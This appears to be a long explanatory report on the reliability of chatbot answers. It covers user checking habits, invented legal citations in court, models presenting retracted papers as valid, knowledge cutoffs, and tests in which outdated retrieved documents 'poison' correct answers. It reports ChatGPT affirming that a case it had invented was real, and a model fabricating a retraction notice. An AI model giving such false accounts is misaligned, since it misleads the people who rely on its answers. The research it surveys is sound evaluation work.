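Checking was mostly a habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Those who checked rarely followed the chatbot's sources, and pages it had linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened.

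After allowing for other differences, the odds that a participant answered correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right. The separate results for right and wrong answers show why no single attitude protected people:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Thinking the question hard for a chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |
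| Knowing more about chatbots | No clear effect | More accurate |
| Opening more ordinary web pages | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The discouraging result in the last row comes from questions that were unusually hard to check. Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a participant who searched could easily find a page that repeated the error. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, but the answer counted as correct was 2009, for France. A search can expose a made-up date of birth much more easily. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which checking sources made people better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer, though people still accepted some wrong answers.

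Participants who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using these tools to check answers. But participants did no better on the questions where they used the tools more than they usually did. The higher accuracy may therefore come from differences between participants rather than from the extra checking.

Half of the participants had a chatbot that gave the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and friendly phrases. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large, although chance could more easily explain it, so the warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

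### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in a New York federal court over a knee injury. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, the passenger's lawyers replied with a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge couldn't find them either and ordered the passenger's lawyers to supply copies, and they submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up.

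Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, tried to verify *Varghese* by asking ChatGPT, which had made up the case, whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had invented. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but by May 2025 the database had 116 cases from 12 countries (Willison, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number at about 712 that December. The latest count, which the company Vaquill took from the 10 October 2026 version, is 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. Voss reported 1,598 US cases for June, which is more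 than this later US count, so that figure may have been worldwide or may have come from a different tracker.

These are only the inventions that someone caught and a court wrote about, but courts are well placed to catch them. A standard legal citation gives the volume and page where a decision appears, so a search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the decision doesn't exist. Opposing lawyers gain from exposing a fake, and judges may have to rely on the cited decisions, so both look up citations. A search is less useful when the case is real but doesn't support the lawyer's point, because someone then has to read the decision.

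Scientific papers have no opposing side to check their references. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 24 said they had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. Yet it also reports that 31 of 75 researchers who used AI said they encountered invented citations often or very often. The samples are small, but they suggest that many fake references could get through review.

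Suppose two fields each produce 1,000 invented references a year, and readers look up 90% of references in one field and 5% in the other. Readers will find about 900 fakes in the first field and about 50 in the second. The second field will appear to have the smaller problem, although about 950 of its fakes remain undetected. The problem will also look smaller than it is in business reports and other documents whose references nobody has a reason to look up.

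### When checking costs more than it saves

The lawyers in *Mata* saved themselves research and left the checking to their opponents and the judge. According to Bloomberg Government, judges now complain that invented citations distract them from the substance of cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, which returns the work of checking to them.

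For someone who has to check every claim, using AI saves time only if

time to get the answer + number of claims × time per check < time to do the work without AI

A lawyer who looks up 15 cases at four minutes each spends an hour checking. If the AI saved three hours of research, the lawyer still saves two hours overall. But checking a report with 60 claims at five minutes each takes five hours, and someone who could have written the report in four hours has lost time even before correcting any errors.

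Most readers can instead choose which claims to check. Checking a claim is worthwhile if

P(claim is wrong) × P(check catches the error) × cost of the error > cost of the check

For the earlier system, which gets 24% of its answers wrong, a five-minute check that catches 85% of errors is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 25 minutes. If the system got only 2% wrong, an error would have to waste almost five hours. False alarms, which this calculation leaves out, would raise both figures. A wrong release date for a film will rarely waste that much of anyone's time, but a wrong dose can do far more harm.

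Many searches are about trivial things, so the low rate of clicks on Google's sources is not in itself a sign of carelessness. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of people gave a high-stakes subject as one of their reasons for checking. The habits that Yazan and colleagues recorded are more worrying, because some people check everything, which wastes time, while others check nothing and will miss the errors that matter.

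### Making a check cheaper

If a check takes 30 seconds instead of five minutes, an error needs to waste only a tenth as much time to justify checking. With the system that gets 2% wrong, checking is then worthwhile for an error that would waste half an hour.

A quoted passage beside a claim can save much of the time needed to check it, and a link that opens a document at the relevant sentence saves the reader from searching the rest. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links and wanted sources attached to specific claims. One said she probably wouldn't check the information behind a link if she was in a rush. The preferences of so few people don't show that excerpts help readers catch errors, but Warren and colleagues also cite a fact-checking study in which people engaged more with evidence when it appeared in expandable panels.

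Readers seem more willing to preview a source than to open it. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, so a preview that shows the relevant sentence would reach more people than the linked page. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. Those who had to expand each source to read it did so about four times on average, although the chatbot showed each person about 26 citations. The display changed how people added citations to their essays, but not how many they added.

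Other designs use warnings or colour to direct the reader's attention. TechRepublic reports that warnings about hallucinations had weak and mixed effects. Li and Aral found that colouring text by the model's confidence made people trust answers less, even when some of the colouring marked high confidence. It also reduced clicks and time spent on the answers, whereas reference links increased both.

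A verification button takes almost no effort to use, but its value depends on how it checks the answer. If it only queries the same model again, the reader repeats Schwartz's mistake. Readers also still have to compare a quotation with the claim, since Zhang and colleagues found that a quotation can be genuine without fully supporting the claim. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked and that she didn't need to. Readers may likewise skip the comparison if they take a quotation as proof that someone has already made it.

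## How retracted research is presented as valid

A reader who opens a cited paper and finds the quoted sentence in it may still be relying on research that the journal has retracted. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It called one paper the most relevant and said it was peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. They also asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. ChatGPT was still presenting retracted research as valid in 2026, though two examples can't show how often.

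Retracted papers pass the first three of the five checks a reader must make on a source, because they exist, they open and they contain the claim. The journal no longer endorses them, but the sentences that support the claim are the same as they were before the retraction.

### How the warning gets separated from the paper

When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a separate notice and marks the original, which stays online. One such notice is *Retracted: Dense Convolutional Neural Network for Detection of Cancer from CT Images* (2023), which has its own date and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to each article. In it, the publisher, Hindawi, reports that it found systematic manipulation of the peer-review process and can't vouch for the article. The notice doesn't repeat the article's findings, so a search for those findings may turn up the article without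 the notice.

The publisher can mark a paper as retracted only on the copies it controls. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) points out that researchers post papers on preprint servers and other websites, and these copies may not be marked. Articles that cited the paper before its retraction stay unchanged.

In training, a language model processes a retracted paper, its copies, the articles that cite it and its retraction notice as separate pieces of text. Nothing in training ensures that the model will connect the notice with the others. If the journal retracts the paper after the model's knowledge cutoff, the training text doesn't include the notice.

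A tool that uses retrieval can find newer information, but it often works from an index, a stored catalogue of titles, abstracts and other details. The reader sees a warning only if the index records the retraction, the software passes that record to the model, and the model mentions it in the answer. An entry that the index copied before the retraction and never updated won't show the retraction. Aaron Tay, a librarian, told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time.

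### What models remember without a search

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested what models retain from training alone. He chose 161 retracted articles that had drawn wide attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, which models should have had the best chance of learning about. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. He gave three open-weight models without web access each article's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted.

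GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19. Each model described the remaining papers, 82% to 88% of the total, as not retracted.

Thelwall also asked about 34,070 valid articles from eight journals. When the models saw the full texts, they wrongly called an article retracted 55 times and correctly called an article valid 48,977 times. Another 46,968 replies contained no answer or were not in the required format. When the models saw only titles and abstracts, as they had for the retracted articles, they wrongly called an article retracted 28 times. The table combines the three models' usable answers from titles and abstracts.

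| | Answer: retracted | Answer: not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted articles | 73 | 410 |
| Valid articles | 28 | 48,803 |

The models missed 85% of the retractions, the cases a reader needs to know about. Overall, 99.1% of their answers are still right, because nearly all the articles in the test are valid. A program that printed "not retracted" for every article would score 99.0%.

The models answered "not retracted" for 85% of retracted articles and almost 100% of valid ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.85. By the odds formula, a reader who sees a 5% chance that a journal has retracted a paper should lower that estimate only to about 4.3% after this answer. The answer "retracted" is strong evidence of retraction in this test, but the models gave it for few of the retracted articles.

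The models had learned something about these retractions. All three recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have overlapped on about 0.5 articles. But they often explained a wrong answer by saying that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests that they had searched the text in front of them instead of using what they had learned. They did better with a visible label. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to have titles beginning "RETRACTED:", and when given the full texts, the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

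Even when a model recognised that a paper had been retracted, its explanation of why was usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and poor reproducibility. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing, and there were concerns about the reliability of the electrical data. For one valid mathematics article, a model invented an entire retraction notice, with a journal, a volume number and an accusation of plagiarism. Only the article's title was real, so a reader can't tell from a retraction notice's wording whether it is genuine.

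A model also can't make up for missing information by judging the research itself. When Thelwall asked Gemma whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, it answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal. In a manual check of 30 articles, the alleged errors were plausible in only two.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) ran an older, indirect test in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* They had GPT-4o mini rate the quality of 217 prominent articles, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under criticism. The model rated each article 30 times from the title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles had an average score between 3 and 4 on a four-point scale.

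Two other articles had entered the test by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and they averaged only 1.01 and 1.13. Including the notice in the input probably affected the ratings, although a notice also describes no research that could earn a high score.

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers supported the claim at least partly, and 1% called it false. The model endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, though the evidence for that species is a forged fossil and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about some health topics, including ivermectin and face masks for COVID-19. Only three of the 61 retractions came after the model's knowledge cutoff, so an early cutoff doesn't explain the result.

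### What search tools pass on

Web search should help, since a search can find a notice that the model never learned. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, a tool had five tasks:

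1. Give an overview of research on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper.
4. Answer whether the journal had retracted it.
5. Explain why.

An overview failed if it included the retracted paper without a warning. Vague phrases such as "heavily criticized" didn't count as a warning. The researchers asked each question twice, and the last column shows how often the two replies got different marks.

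| Tool | All five tasks right (of 15 papers) | Paper in an overview without a warning (of 15) | Mark changed on repeating (of 75 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

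The bottom three tools are designed for research, and none of them handled any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on databases that don't update regularly from sources such as PubMed, the main index of medical research. General chatbots search more widely, so they are more likely to find a notice or news report about a retraction.

The first column is strict, since one vague answer in five was enough to fail. The second may be too lenient, because a tool passed whether it never found the paper or found it and left it out. So Copilot's low count doesn't show that it recognised retractions well. Fifteen papers, 13 of them medical, are also too few to rank tools with similar scores. Newer or paid versions may do better.

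Questions about a single paper produce more citations of retracted work. MIT Technology Review reports that Weikuan Gu's team asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. GPT-4o referred to retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three. In June 2025, the magazine's journalists asked four research tools questions based on the same 21 papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning a retraction.

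Gu also worked on *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested three chatbots on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. The study turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?", so the right answer was to name the retracted paper and warn that it had been retracted. GPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and recognised the retraction in 46 (or 47, according to the study's text). Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognised the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so its low count of retracted citations doesn't mean it was the safest of the three.

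### Why the same tool catches one retraction and misses another

Aaron Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* compares two retracted papers from 2020. The retraction of the first, on mentorship in science, was widely discussed, including in other journal articles. The second paper's retraction, in June 2021, drew one post on the website Retraction Watch and a brief comment elsewhere.

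Ai2 Scholar QA described the criticism and retraction of the first paper, but summarised the second as if it were valid. Tay suspects that the tool's information about the first retraction came from articles that cited the paper, and no such articles discussed the second. The research tool Undermind flagged the second paper as retracted but not the first. Only its record of the second paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. The deep research systems from OpenAI and Google, which search the open web, found both retractions.

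An AI summary can omit a retraction even when the paper's record shows it. The search engine scite displayed a retraction label for the mentorship paper in its ordinary results, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the label. A multi-step agent could also lose the label if its notes kept the paper's findings but left out the retraction label at the front of the title.

Chatbots can also omit the warning when a user uploads the retracted paper itself. Tay gave ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's o3 model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro an unmarked copy of a retracted paper, then a copy with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. Both summarised each copy without a warning. The models Thelwall tested identified labels in titles, but Thelwall had asked them about retraction, which most people don't think to do when they ask for a summary. Tay's results are one person's tests of a few papers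 on models that are now old, so they illustrate how the warning gets lost but not how often current tools omit it.

### Asking a chatbot to check a reference list

A cautious author might ask a chatbot which papers in a reference list have been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test of this check by Konradin Metze and colleagues. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. It included the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list, and his 50 most cited papers that remain valid. The other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt.

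On average, the chatbots correctly flagged fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. A flag on one of Boldt's papers therefore had a likelihood ratio below 3, making it far weaker evidence of retraction than a "retracted" answer in Thelwall's test. The difference between Boldt and his namesakes suggests that the chatbots' answers depended partly on the author's reputation.

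The researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again in July, using both the original prompt and a shorter one. In the first round, in April, the chatbots had sorted the papers into retracted and not retracted, but now they also described some as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk papers to verify". Metze considers this hedging useless in practice. A list of papers to check could save time if it reliably contained nearly all the retracted ones, but otherwise an author still has to look up every paper on the original list.

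### When a retracted claim is true

A chatbot that repeats a claim from a retracted paper hasn't necessarily told the reader something false, because some reasons for retraction leave the findings intact. Thelwall and colleagues list the main causes as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct such as fraud, and mistakes. Fraud and mistakes undermine the evidence, but a study that lacked proper consent may still have measured something correctly, and a duplicate may accurately repeat a sound paper. Hindawi wrote that its notice about the cancer-detection article was meant only to alert readers that the peer review was compromised.

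A retracted finding isn't necessarily false, but an answer that cites it should still mention the retraction. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a study then supports it with a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. If the reader learns that the researchers invented their data, the study no longer counts as evidence and the probability should return to 20%. If the researchers copied the result from someone else's sound paper, the 60% still holds, but the reader should cite that paper instead. A reader who doesn't know about the retraction will stay at 60% in both cases.

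Readers need to know why a paper was retracted, not only that it was. Labenbacher and colleagues' fifth task is therefore a fair test, and the invented explanations that Thelwall found are more than a minor fault. An answer can also properly discuss retracted papers, for example in a history of a scientific fraud. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude retracted papers or label them clearly, while for general chatbots, clearly stating that a paper was retracted may be more practical than excluding it.

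### Researchers cite retracted papers too

Human authors also miss or ignore retractions. Hsiao and Schneider (2022) examined 13,252 passages that cited medical research after its retraction and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. In The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Jodi Schneider said the results of the GPT-4o mini test did not surprise her, partly because researchers constantly cite retracted work themselves.

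The soy-label paper that ChatGPT recommended has 94 citations, 19 of them from after its retraction, according to McIntosh and Agrawal. The TIGIT paper has 529, including 60 from after its retraction. *Post retraction citations in context*, a study from 2017, describes a cancer-research article that a journal retracted for plagiarism ten months after publishing it. Other authors went on to cite it more than a hundred times. The researchers could read 11 of the citing papers from 2015 and 2016, and all 11 cited the article approvingly. None of the recent citing papers cited the article its authors had copied from.

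GPT-4o gave warnings in 46 of 74 answers, which looks respectable by this standard, though the comparison is loose because the chatbot had to identify a particular study, while authors cite papers in passing. The two problems also make each other worse. When someone cites a paper approvingly after its retraction, a model may learn from the new text or a search tool may retrieve it, and nothing in the citation shows that the journal has withdrawn the paper.

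### Looking up the status

The most direct remedy is to check each cited paper against a list of retractions. Retraction Watch maintains the best-known list, and Crossref, the organisation that registers most journal articles' DOIs, distributes it free. Tay recommends that tools consult it routinely. The software would extract the DOI from a search result or an uploaded file, look it up, and use ordinary code to attach any warning, so that the warning appears even if the language model doesn't mention it. If the user has a reason to read a retracted paper, the software could also give the model the retraction notice.

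Checking papers against a list of retractions works only for papers that are on the list. Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, told MIT Technology Review that its database isn't comprehensive, because people have to make the entries by hand for them to be accurate. Matching can also fail. When Thelwall and colleagues combined Retraction Watch's data with retractions from the index Scopus, they had 56,705 different DOIs but couldn't remove all the duplicates, because some journals had given the retraction notice its own DOI and the two sources had recorded special characters in titles differently. A copy of a paper on a personal website may have no DOI.

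Publishers' labels also vary. MIT Technology Review mentions "correction", "expression of concern", "erratum" and "retracted", which publishers apply for many reasons. In 2024, the American standards organisation NISO issued CREC (Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern), which recommends that publishers label retracted articles in the title, link the article and the notice to each other, and send the new status to the databases that list the article. Undermind's success with a labelled title shows why labelling the title helps. But CREC is voluntary, and it can't change copies people have already downloaded.

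Some tool makers have begun checking for retracted papers. Consensus started combining retraction data from publishers, data companies, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. When MIT Technology Review repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited five retracted papers, down from 18. Elicit told the magazine that it removed papers flagged as retracted by the research catalogue OpenAlex and was still adding other sources of retraction data. The makers of Ai2 ScholarQA said their tool didn't automatically detect retracted papers.

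Scopus AI and Web of Science's research assistant leave retracted papers out of their answers. This is simple and protects a reader who is exploring a topic. But someone who already relies on a retracted paper gets no warning and may take its absence for a gap in the search. This approach also leaves in unretracted papers that build on the retracted one. Tay mentions the Feet of Clay detector, a program that may help find papers that depend heavily on retracted work.

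Developers may do more to account for retractions if tests reward it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes that evaluations of AI systems for science should measure whether they do so. Some of these systems use an automated reviewer to choose which ideas to pursue, and Chauhan argues that a reviewer that ignores retractions may favour ideas that rest on withdrawn evidence. Any such evaluation should score missed retractions separately from correct answers about valid papers. Otherwise, if 1% of the papers in a test were retracted, a system could score 99% without ever mentioning a retraction.

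A reader can check without AI whether a single paper has been retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a 2021 breast-cancer paper that the journal retracted on 12 May 2025, and notes that both the publisher and PubMed had correctly marked it as retracted. Many downloaded papers also have a "Check for updates" button that leads to the article's current status. The check has to be recent. Anyone who looked up the breast-cancer paper in April 2025 would have found no retraction, and a report written that month would still cite it without a warning today.

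## How outdated facts are presented as current

A page that was correct when written but is now out of date often has nothing to indicate the problem, whereas most retracted papers have a notice somewhere and a dead link is obvious at once. A language model can pass on an outdated fact that it learned in training, before the fact changed, or that it found in an old document while answering.

### The knowledge cutoff

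Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for many of their models. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives separate dates for the end of a model's training data and the end of its reliable knowledge. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for both. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the older Claude Haiku 4.5's training data in July 2025, but the company's date for its reliable knowledge is five months earlier. Such gaps probably arise because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training text contains little about the last few months it covers.

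A model may still answer a question when the relevant facts have changed since its training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed treatment or other action. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign that they might be out of date.

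To find when models' knowledge really ends, Pęzik and colleagues asked them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. The researchers told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Dates at which scores dropped |
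|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, and the cutoff date its developer gives can be too late. On questions about events after September 2023, GPT-OSS averaged 0.19 out of 2 but declined or evaded only 32% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was far more cautious and declined 95% of questions about the period after its second drop in score.

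Several models show two drops in score, or partial cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on those from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It had information about some events in the middle period but not others, so its knowledge has no single cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on a large body of text ending in early 2023, then added a smaller amount of newer text.

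Their results for other models make this explanation doubtful. Eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended the main stage of training at the same point. More likely, they share a source of web text that thins out around then, or the questions become harder.

Cutoffs also differ by subject. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public, and looked for the month when accuracy settled at its lowest level. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached that point in March 2026 on financial market movements, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on economic policy. Its overall accuracy also declined gradually, from October 2025 to June 2026.

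Stated cutoffs can also be too early. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy on financial facts didn't settle at its lowest level until June. Qwen3.8 27B has a measured cutoff of March 2026, but *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test for research agents, lists the developer's cutoff as September 2025.

Recall can fall steeply for facts published after the measured date. Li and colleagues required Sol to state companies' quarterly earnings per share from memory. Its answers were close enough to count as correct for 87% of the figures published before its accuracy began to decline, and for 31% of those published after its accuracy had leveled off. An older model's results on the same questions suggest that about nine percentage points of this drop occurred because the later questions were harder.

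Models are also bad at identifying where their knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated American facts, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts dated after mid-2021, two years before its knowledge of news events ran out, but it often claimed to know figures dated up to early 2023. GPT-5 underestimated its knowledge. It answered 76% of the harder questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts, and it was right about 61% of those it said it didn't know.

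### The date in the prompt

Chatbot software can give a model the current date in its instructions. A reply may then open with "As of December 2026" even when the facts that follow come from training that ended months earlier.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models have two separate notions of the present. One shows in verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was", and for a year far enough ahead it will continue with "will". The year at which present and future forms become more likely than past ones is the year the model implicitly treats as the present. In 13 models that had completed only pretraining, this year was within about ten months of the end of the training data on average.

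The other notion, learned in post-training, is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers told a small model that the current year was 1900, 1901 and so on up to 2250. It stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. The best of the larger models they tested stated every year correctly but adjusted its tenses in only 53% of cases.

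Verb tense is only a small part of what a model learns about time, and the study didn't test whether these models gave outdated facts. Qian and colleagues' results are more relevant to the reader's problem. When they told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed because the prompt didn't change what it knew.

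A wrong date can also make a model's answers less accurate. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that some dates lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by 10 percentage points or more. In those cases, 11% to 52% of the replies contained a refusal or questioned the date. The standard instructions for these models also state their knowledge cutoff, so a date such as 1941 would mean the present came before the end of their training data.

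### Detecting outdated knowledge

A wrong answer about a current office-holder may be an outdated name or an invented one. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separated these errors using 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They compared each answer with a dated list of everyone who had held the position. From these comparisons they distinguished five states of knowledge, which they illustrated with Llama 2 7B, a model whose training ended in September 2022.

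| State | Changed since training? | Question | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and correct | No | Chair of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete but once current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
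| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania when the model's training ended in September 2022, so "Wolf" was the right answer at that time. Josh Shapiro succeeded him in January 2023, too late for the model to have learned it. If the model had named Tom Corbett, who left office in 2015, the answer would have counted as stale recall, because it was already out of date when training ended. Naming someone who had never been governor would have counted as confabulation. All three answers would look the same to a reader who didn't know the state's politics.

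Elbadry and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of six models to detect whether the answer to a question had changed since training, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. Other methods, including several based on the model's confidence and semantic entropy, averaged 0.49 to 0.57, which is close to chance. The models gave about 31% of their outdated answers with more confidence than the typical correct answer.

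The test used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well by detecting a recent year in the question, since a fact about 2014 can't have changed after 2022. A second set of probes distinguished stale recall from confabulation with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99.

A probe can't detect events that happened after training. After further experiments, Elbadry and colleagues concluded that the signal instead reflects competition between possible holders of a position. If so, it would indicate that a fact is likely to have changed, which would help in deciding when to search the web, but a probe alone doesn't supply the new name. The models seem to make little use of the signal. When the researchers removed it from Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed.

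These models had 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, and every question concerned a position or company that passes to a new holder on a known date. Medical advice often changes more gradually. The data for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, included only 18 stale recalls and 19 answers like "Wolf".

### Old documents that overturn right answers

Retrieval is the usual remedy for a model's outdated memory. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested what happens when the retrieved document is outdated. They collected 317 reversals in official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, vitamin D with calcium was once standard advice for preventing fractures, but medical bodies have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. Each reversal comes with a question, the current and former answers, and an official source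 for each answer.

When given no documents, all 12 models in the main test did well on 33 medical questions whose answers had changed years before training. On the 87 questions whose answers had recently been reversed, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. The recent questions may also be harder for other reasons, but the results suggest that outdated memory causes many errors.

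The researchers then took the questions a model had answered correctly on its own and added the outdated evidence. They measured

poisoning rate = right answers that turn wrong with the old document / right answers without it

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 53 medical questions right in the comparison below. When the researchers gave it an old document with no instruction about how to use it, the model got 16 of those questions wrong, a poisoning rate of 30%. The researchers also varied the document's label and the instruction. The stronger instruction included the words "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation".

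| Label and instruction | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Year only, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current", no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Year only, told to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current", told to follow it | 66% | 76% |

The first row best shows how an old search result affects answers in ordinary use. A model instructed to put a document above its own knowledge is following its instructions when it relies on an outdated one, though the user still gets a wrong answer. The false label "most current" had a large effect on Qwen when there was no instruction, and little or no effect in the other cases.

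The researchers wrote each document in this experiment from the official sources, as a single line giving a year and a recommendation. A full guideline might contain clues to its age that a model could use, or it might be more persuasive. The comparison used only about 50 questions per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

With the instruction and the "most current" label, poisoning rates for four open-weight models ranged from 17% to 91% across the four subjects. Rates were highest in medicine for every model and lowest in software for three of the four. Larger models were not consistently safer. When given current documents instead, six models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. The models could use documents well, but they often relied on them even when the advice no longer applied.

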